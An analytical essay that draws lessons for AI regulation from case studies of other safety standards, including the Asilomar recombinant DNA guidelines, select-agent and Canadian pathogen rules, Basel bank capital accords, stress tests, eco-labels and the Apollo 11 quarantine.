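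The organizers kept the agenda narrow by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss the technology's effects on society, but didn't. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it left out questions that the public cared about. Even so, three eminent scientists, including James Watson, voted against the organizers' final document.

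NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Berg told Grace that companies followed them better than almost any academic centre, although the guidelines bound only NIH's grantees and many people had therefore expected companies to ignore them. Companies had the money to build secure facilities, and Berg thought neighbours would have picketed and closed down any plant known to be flouting the guidelines. Patent licensing also put some commercial pressure on companies. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors, said in 1976 that the university intended to require companies that licensed it to follow the guidelines.

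Hadshar based the 60% finding on this case, and mostly on the word of Berg, who had organized the conference. Yi is more sceptical about how well the guidelines worked. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. That breach fits Hadshar's comparison, because the guidelines bound the university, which had federal funding, but not the companies. But it also suggests that scientists racing for a valuable result may break even a rule that binds them.

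The guidelines took the place of a law, which is the opposite of what Karnofsky hoped voluntary standards would do. One organizer told Hadshar that the Asilomar recommendations were partly a defensive move to keep the issue away from Congress and the public. Grace found that no other federal regulation followed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research, then set up its own review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Congress might not have acted otherwise, so 70% seems about right.

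The lack of a law did little harm in this case, because the research turned out to be fairly safe and NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. But because the research was fairly safe, nobody knows whether the precautions were good enough. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if the organism could destroy civilization, they would delay its destruction by only about a month. AI companies might also back a voluntary standard to avoid a law, and the public could lose a great deal if that standard were weak and the danger real.

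### The US list of select agents

Hadshar's overview doesn't address several of the call's questions, chiefly who audits laboratories and how well, what compliance costs, and what happens to an organization that stops complying. It also doesn't cover who writes and revises the rules. Two narrower studies on Karnofsky's public list answer some of these questions.

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the select agent regulations. It draws on official reviews, published research and interviews with three former officials who had worked with the program as inspectors. A laboratory must register for each agent it wants to use. The FBI checks its staff, and government inspectors visit before registration and every three years afterwards. They also make at least one visit in between, often without warning.

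A study of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections revealed more of the high-risk ones. Two of the former officials said that laboratories can tidy up and fudge data before a visit they know about. The program uses its own inspectors, most of whom have relevant advanced degrees, rather than outside auditors. One interviewee complained that some inspectors come straight from university and get five days of training.

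The evidence of the program's benefit is the registrations and experiments it has blocked. From 2003 to 2016, it suspended or revoked 10 registrations, when about 300 organizations were registered. From 2014 to 2021, it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission. Twenty needed it, and the program denied eight of those. The US had no national rules on using these agents before the program, so it has probably stopped some dangerous work. But these figures don't show how many accidents it prevented, and the three interviewees who called registration effective had worked for the agency that runs it.

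The program's main weakness is its list, which covers pathogens already known to be dangerous but leaves out most of those that someone could engineer to become dangerous. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether regulators could replace the list with predictions from genetic sequences. It concluded that sufficiently reliable predictions were decades away, and perhaps more than a century. It also warned that the ability to predict a dangerous sequence would come with the ability to design one.

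One interviewee said that regulators fear liability, which may be another reason they prefer lists. If an accident happens under a checklist, they can say that the laboratory should have followed it, but they might share the blame if their own inspectors had judged the risk acceptable.

The Federal Select Agent Program still regulated a list of agents in December 2025, according to its fact sheet (2025). Separate policies cover experiments that could make other pathogens more dangerous, but only when the government funds the research. Hadshar listed three such policies, from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The White House replaced them with a single policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy and, in the meantime, to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more harmful or contagious).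 He also asked for a strategy to cover research done without federal money.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw several lessons for AI:

- Governments could require a licence to develop the riskiest models as well as to release them. A pathogen can escape during research, and thieves can steal a model before its release.
- Government inspectors can learn to audit a technical field, given continuous training and outside advice. High salaries in the AI industry would make hiring them harder.
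- Regulators should combine checklists for known dangers with case-by-case risk assessment, and keep some tests secret so that companies can't train models to pass them.
- If nobody can assess the risk reliably, it may be necessary to slow or pause development.

They admit that some of their lessons are ideas AI experts already had reason to favour, not conclusions from evidence about the program. The case most strongly supports the first lesson, since it shows that the US can license research itself. But licensing is easier for pathogens than for AI, because a regulator can name the dangerous pathogens in advance.

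### Canada's broader law

Hadshar's second study, *A case study of regulation done well* (Arb Research), took about 16 hours. It relies mainly on Canadian government documents and a conversation with an employee of the regulator, the Centre for Biosecurity. Canada passed its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act in 2009, and it came fully into force in 2015. The Act covers companies, universities and government laboratories, regardless of who funds the research.

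Canada also uses lists, but a gap in them matters less because a scientist who wants to work with an unlisted organism must first submit a risk assessment, so that the regulator can classify it. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens face an inspection every year. Those that handle moderately dangerous ones face one about every eight years, although they account for a disproportionate number of exposures. All licence holders must report accidents, and the regulator does not punish them for reporting. Scientists must also give notice before they make a pathogen more dangerous, but this notice goes to their own institution's licence holder and safety officer.

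Hadshar thought it 75% likely that the system is quite effective compared with others, and 70% likely that it handles extreme events less well than ordinary ones. The favourable evidence includes timely responses to 98% of compliance problems in 2021–22, only one prosecution since 2009, and no revoked licences. But the 98% figure measures how quickly laboratories fix problems, not how many they have. About 5% of licence holders have an exposure incident each year, and there are no figures from before the law to compare this with.

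Anderson-Samways and Acharya count revoked registrations as evidence that the US program works, while Hadshar counts the absence of revocations as evidence that Canadian laboratories comply. Either interpretation could be right. A regulator that never revokes a licence may have careful licensees, or it may be reluctant to use its power, as California's wildfire regulator was. Outcome data could settle the matter, but neither country has enough of it.

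The Canada Gazette's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2014) estimated that the new rules would cost about 8,500 laboratories a total of C$2.41 million in the first year, or less than C$300 each. The government would spend C$6.82 million. It charges no licence fees, so taxpayers pay most of the cost.

The government argued that a SARS-type outbreak would do more than 200 times as much damage as the rules cost in a year, so even a 0.5% reduction in the annual risk would justify them. The arithmetic requires a reduction of up to half a percentage point, which is a higher bar than it sounds. If laboratories caused such an outbreak once a century on average, the annual risk would be 1%, and the rules might have to prevent half of those outbreaks to pay for themselves through this benefit alone.

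Canada has a conflict of interest similar to the one Hadshar found at NIH. In 2019 the regulator belonged to the same agency as the National Microbiology Laboratory, apparently the only laboratory in the country handling the most dangerous pathogens. One of the laboratory's own analysts could therefore investigate an accident there.

Hadshar knew of no voluntary standard that had influenced the Canadian law. The government seems to have initiated the law after the 2001 anthrax attacks and the realization that existing law covered little beyond imports. The official Hadshar spoke to had worked in tobacco regulation and found laboratories much more eager to comply than tobacco companies had been. The official expected commercial motives to be stronger in AI.

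### Biosafety levels as a model for AI

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, on biosafety levels. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company left the definition of level 4 for later. Similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't borrow the biosafety name.

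The idea of matching precautions to the estimated risk goes back at least to Asilomar, but the risk is harder to estimate for AI. A laboratory can look up the recommended level for a familiar pathogen, while an AI developer has to test each new model and may not know what to test for. Testing a new model is more like the Canadian procedure for assessing an unlisted organism. The Canadian official told Hadshar that it would be hard to justify putting a completely unknown pathogen in the highest risk group without evidence. Anthropic was more cautious in May 2025, when it applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

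Biosafety levels also assume that the dangerous thing stays in the laboratory. According to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, the approach that came out of Asilomar largely equated physical containment with safety. This makes it a poor fit for organisms that people intend to release, such as genetically modified crops. Commercial AI models are more like these crops, because companies make money by letting millions of people use the models. Containment can help stop thieves from copying a model, but biosafety levels offer little guidance on how to make widespread use safe.

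## Studies based on documents and history: finance, research ethics, labels and others

Containment doesn't work for banks either, because their usefulness comes from dealing with millions of customers and with each other. Regulators instead let them take risks and try to make sure they can survive the losses. Karnofsky's public list includes studies of two sets of such rules for banks, of environmental labels, and of the quarantine after the first Moon landing. These studies rely mostly on documents, so many of their claims are easier to check than those of an unnamed expert, although documents rarely show what would have happened without the rules.

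### How bank capital rules spread

Conrad Kunadu spent about six weeks on *Scaling and Sustaining Standards* (2023), a study of the Basel Accords that draws partly on interviews. The accords are international banking standards, mainly about how much capital banks must have. Capital is roughly the money that belongs to a bank's shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first accord, Basel I, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. A loan to a company counted in full and a home mortgage counted half. A bank with $100 million of each therefore had $150 million of weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

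The accords grew out of the 1974 collapse of Herstatt, a German bank that had lost bets on the dollar. American banks had sold it Deutschmarks and never received the dollars they were owed. Central bankers from the G10, a group of rich countries, then set up a committee to improve bank supervision. The committee took until 1988 to produce Basel I. Much of the pressure for it came from the US, which feared that laxer rules were giving Japanese banks an advantage. The committee called for a new standard in 1999 and finished Basel II in 2004, but countries were still introducing it when the 2008 financial crisis struck. Basel III followed in 2010.

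The committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions and leaves enforcement to them. Even so, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted the accords to some degree. Kunadu attributes this mainly to years of consultation, but also to the G10 holding most of the world's banking capital and being able to start without everyone else.

Some of this adoption is shallow. *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, from Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, tracks eleven developing countries and regions. In 2015 only three had implemented any part of Basel II or III. By January 2019 all but Ethiopia had, though a single component was enough to count. The programme's *Key findings* describe "mock compliance", in which a country formally adopts the rules but doesn't put them into practice. Formal adoption can help politicians who want to attract foreign investors and domestic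 banks that want a better reputation abroad, even if the rules do little.

Kunadu was not excited about trying to develop similar international standards for AI soon. Bankers agreed on what a banking crisis looked like and wanted to avoid one, whereas AI experts still disagree about the danger. Kunadu expected the effort to be less successful without many early warnings short of a catastrophe, and advised against relying on standards to slow AI development, since agreement takes so long. But Kunadu did think voluntary standards were worth starting in 2023, because they would establish the people, agenda and infrastructure for later ones. The history supports this, since the Basel committee existed for 14 years before it produced a capital rule. The results were less encouraging, since the banks still didn't have enough capital twenty years after Basel I.

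### Stress tests and credit ratings

After the 2008 crisis, central banks began to test whether large banks could survive a disaster. In the usual procedure, as Kathryn Judge describes it in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the regulator writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling asset prices. The bank supplies its data, and the regulator's model estimates how the bank would fare. An anonymous author studied these tests for Karnofsky's project, mostly from academic papers and central banks' reports. In the US system the author describes, a bank that failed had to submit a less risky plan, and the regulator could stop it from paying dividends.

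Under an older stress test, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant US mortgage companies, passed easily and then needed a $191 billion bailout. Their regulator had not updated its model, apparently because the law required it to tell the companies about any changes. The model's worst scenario was a 13% fall in house prices, but they fell by 18%. The model also left out the effect of a crash on the companies' future income. The anonymous author doubts that 13% was clearly a mistake at the time, because a regulator that tests for worse disasters will also fail more companies that are sound. AI developers face the same trade-off when they decide how dangerous a test result has to be before they delay a model.

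The author's main advice for AI is to keep the details of tests secret. As of 2023, the US Federal Reserve did not show banks its models, and it used new scenarios every year. Credit rating agencies had done almost the opposite before the crisis by helping to design the mortgage securities they later rated, which nearly guaranteed good ratings. The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, and there were so few of these banks that the agencies had to avoid annoying them. Since 1975, US rules had required some investors to hold only securities with good ratings from approved agencies, so the agencies' mistakes had much wider effects.

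The author feared that AI audits would fail in the same way if developers paid the auditors and knew the tests in advance. The Illinois audit law still lets developers pay their auditors.

Some evidence suggests that bank stress tests matter. Share prices moved unusually when the results came out, so investors were learning something new. Citigroup lost about 6% of its market value after failing in 2014. Tested banks also gamed the tests a little, by paying shareholders less than other banks did in the quarter before a test and more in the other quarters. None of this shows that the tests prevent crises, because crises are too rare to measure the tests' effect on them.

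Oversight can also lag behind the risk a company poses. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, had passed $50 billion in assets in 2017 and $100 billion in 2020, but its supervisors were used to treating it as a regional bank and didn't keep up. An AI start-up with a very capable model could likewise stay below the $500 million revenue threshold in New York and California for a while.

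The author credits much of the tests' success to the independence of central banks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a weaker regulator. In Europe, an agency other than the central bank ran the first tests and missed problems at banks that failed soon afterwards. The European Central Bank's tests in 2014 went much better. The author concludes that this strengthens the case for involving the US military in AI regulation, since the military and the Fed are the only two US institutions with career professionals in senior posts. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because the Fed also had decades of experience with banks, while the military has no comparable experience of supervising private companies.

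### Examiners who work inside the company

Karnofsky had been unable to confirm that some financial regulators work every day inside the companies they supervise. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has long assigned examiners to work full-time at the largest ones.

Anthropic used this comparison in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), when it announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

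The comparison with bank examiners is fair on access. Someone with an employee's access can follow a decision while the company is making it, whereas an outsider who visits for a week sees what the company has prepared. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and METR has no legal power over Anthropic. METR has more freedom to publish, because US bank examiners must generally keep their findings confidential. The arrangement's effect therefore depends on how much Anthropic minds public criticism and how narrow the redactions are. Resident examiners of either kind may also come to sympathize with the people they see every day.

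### Eco-labels without the force of law

Green Seal and SCS are private organizations that certify products as good for the environment, and certification is voluntary. Both began labelling work in 1989, before any other such programme in the US. *Green Seal and SCS* (Stewart, 2023) traces their history through press reports, government studies and the organizations' own documents.

A manufacturer that wants Green Seal's label applies, pays a fee, and submits data on the product's ingredients, packaging and performance. Green Seal then visits the factory by appointment. The licence lasts a year, and renewing it requires another fee and a questionnaire about any changes. Green Seal visits the factory again every third year. In 2018 the fee was typically $3,500 to $10,000 a year. Changing the product can cost much more than the fee. Stewart compared two kinds of office paper from the same brand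 and found that paper with 30% recycled content cost about 25% more than paper with none ($61 versus $49 for 5,000 sheets).

SCS mostly certifies single claims, such as the percentage of recycled material in a product. Some products with its recycled content label contain as little as 5% recycled material. The label confirms that the manufacturer's claim is true but doesn't require the manufacturer to do better. New York's RAISE Act has a similar limit.

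Both organizations hoped to influence shoppers. In a 1989 survey, 77% of Americans said that a company's environmental reputation affected what they bought. But by 1994 Green Seal had certified products from only nine companies. Its former president blamed consumers for not behaving as they had told pollsters they would. Green Seal also had no advertising budget.

Government purchasing helped much more. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began developing a policy for federal agencies to buy greener products, and Stewart found that Green Seal had a small influence on it. In 1999 the EPA still said it couldn't offer a list of approved private labels, but in 2016 it recommended certifications from both organizations. More than 100 federal, state and local purchasing policies now specify Green Seal, and they seem to account for most of the demand for its label.

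Stewart draws no lesson for AI, but a fairly obvious one is that governments could refuse to buy AI systems from developers that don't meet a safety standard, without first passing a law that binds the whole industry. This wouldn't affect developers that don't want government customers. It would also take a while if the standard first had to earn officials' trust, as Green Seal's did over more than two decades.

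The labels are also a partial answer to the LessWrong commenter who asked for cases in which nobody knew how to measure safety. Life-cycle analysis is meant to add up all of a product's environmental effects, from raw materials to disposal. In the early 1990s there was no standard way to do it, and two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether disposable or reusable diapers were better. Green Seal settled for a shorter method and started with simpler products. SCS kept the full analysis and put the results on a detailed "report card", which critics thought too complicated for shoppers. Either compromise is tolerable for a product like soap, but an AI standard that began with whatever was easy to measure might leave out the worst dangers.

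Industry also opposed the labels. Around 1996, Procter & Gamble and a grocery manufacturers' association founded a coalition to lobby for trade rules restricting eco-labels, and it grew to represent about 3,000 companies. The coalition mostly failed, but Green Seal's former president said that fighting it took a lot of time and money. Stewart shows that the labels eventually spread, but the evidence is about certified products and purchasing policies, so it's unclear how much pollution the labels prevented.

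### Approval in advance: research ethics and Apollo 11

US medical researchers often need approval before they start. This rule followed the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The National Research Act became law in 1974, and the health department began to require institutional review boards, committees that examine a study's plans, to review all research on people that the department supported, according to the CDC's *Effects on Research*. Like the early rules on recombinant DNA, the requirement was a condition of federal funding, so a similar AI rule would miss companies that rely on private investors.

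The same Public Health Service was the main outside check on NASA's precautions against germs from the Moon. Georgia Ray's *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* (2024) covers this episode and relies mostly on two published histories. It is the only study here of precautions against a danger that nobody had observed.

In 1959 only a few scientists were worried about contamination, including the biologist Joshua Lederberg. He first worried that spacecraft would contaminate the Moon and ruin the search for life there, which led to the question of what they might bring back. In 1963 Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked NASA at a budget hearing what it planned to do about alien life, and NASA had no plan. The next year, 30 representatives of government agencies and universities met and agreed unanimously that precautions were necessary, including at least three weeks of isolation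 for the astronauts. By 1966 NASA could not go ahead without precautions, because the Public Health Service and the Department of Agriculture had to approve the release of anything from the Moon.

That year NASA asked Congress for $9.1 million for a quarantine laboratory in Houston. According to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, no politician would publicly risk letting lunar germs kill everyone, even though most scientists dismissed the idea. Ray, however, writes that a House subcommittee at first left the money out, because some members disliked the cost and thought Texas already had enough NASA projects. NASA then spent two weeks reviewing 27 existing facilities and reported that only the army's biological weapons laboratory was suitable, and it was busy. Congress eventually approved $8.1 million. Construction ended up costing about $18 million, less than 0.1% of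 what the Apollo programme spent through 1969.

The precautions got weaker as they became inconvenient. NASA had planned to lift the sealed capsule out of the sea with the astronauts inside. But engineers found that the cabin could get dangerously hot unless it let air out, and that no ship's crane could safely lift it with the crew aboard. The astronauts instead climbed out into a raft in special suits, which turned out to leak. The committee overseeing the quarantine had objected, but NASA overruled it. Scientists also wanted the rocks for research, so only about 5% of the expected material went to safety tests on mice, shrimp and other organisms. (An earlier plan had included alligators.)

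The astronauts stayed healthy, and NASA released them after 21 days. But the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot later showed from archives that the quarantine had failed, as Scoles reported in *Cosmic luck* (2023). Degroot concluded that it looked like a success "only because it was not needed." Equipment in the laboratory cracked, leaked or flooded, and 24 workers came into contact with lunar material. NASA told the public that it could protect the planet, although scientists at the 1964 meeting had expected containment of a lunar microbe to fail and thought that quarantine could at best slow its spread until someone found a countermeasure.

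Degroot's work also corrects Ray's on one point. Ray found no sign that the people involved had worried about human extinction, but Degroot found that NASA officials knew there was a small risk of an existential threat. Someone who spends a few weeks reading published histories can easily miss something like this.

Apollo matters for AI as evidence that a government will sometimes pay to prevent a purely theoretical disaster. It helped that the precautions were cheap compared with the programme and that an outside agency could withhold approval. But the Public Health Service did not certify the laboratory until May 1969, two months before the launch. Refusing at that point would have been very hard, even though rehearsals had repeatedly gone wrong. A regulator that had to approve an AI model days before its release would be in much the same position.

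### Where the studies agree and clash

The studies suggest that an auditor's independence depends on more than who pays. Green Seal takes fees from the manufacturers it certifies, yet Stewart reports no failure comparable to the collapse of the credit ratings. One likely reason is that Green Seal could lose any one soap maker without serious harm, while the rating agencies depended on a few powerful banks, as an AI auditor would on a few powerful developers. The Public Health Service took no fees from NASA but still could not easily refuse it. California's wildfire regulator had a similar problem with its safety certificates.

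The studies contain little information about cost. Stewart gives fees and a few prices, and Ray gives a construction budget, but neither finance study estimates what the rules cost the banks. These cases therefore don't show how expensive a standard can get before companies stop adopting it.

The two studies differ on how standards get adopted. Kunadu found that international agreement takes many years of consultation, but stress tests spread around the world quickly and without coordination. The anonymous author expected countries to weaken their tests to attract banks but found no sign that they had, although banks do move some business to places with lighter rules. One explanation for the quick spread is that the American tests of 2009 visibly calmed the markets, and other central banks wanted the same result. An AI safety standard may never have such an obvious success, because its purpose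 is to prevent harm, and harm that is prevented is hard to see.

Both finance authors concluded that strong rules tend to come only after a disaster. Apollo and Asilomar are counterexamples. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also passed before any AI catastrophe, though the anonymous author might consider them too weak to count.

### What the choice of cases leaves open

The authors chose their own cases, and nearly all chose standards that had lasted long enough to become well known. Suppose 100 voluntary standards start and 90 collapse within a few years. Someone who studies five of the survivors may find that all five consulted widely and revised their rules often. But the 90 failures may have done the same, in which case these practices wouldn't explain why the five survived. Kunadu's conclusion that consensus was the key to Basel's success is plausible, but a single successful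 case can't establish it.

The claim that rules follow disasters has a similar weakness. Banking crises are common, so a historian who looks back from any banking rule will usually find a crisis before it. To test the claim, the historian would also have to count the crises that led to no new rules and the rules adopted early enough to prevent a crisis.

It's also easy to give a standard credit for safety that it didn't cause. No lunar disease broke out after Apollo 11, but none would have broken out without the quarantine either. Similarly, if a central bank tests its banks for ten years without a crisis, the tests may not be the reason.

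Comparisons between similar companies are better evidence. The researchers who noticed banks changing their dividends before stress tests had compared banks above and below the size at which the tests became compulsory. This method works for behaviour that recurs every quarter but is of little use for disasters that happen once in a generation. The revenue threshold in the New York and California laws will allow a similar comparison between AI developers, although very few companies will be near it.
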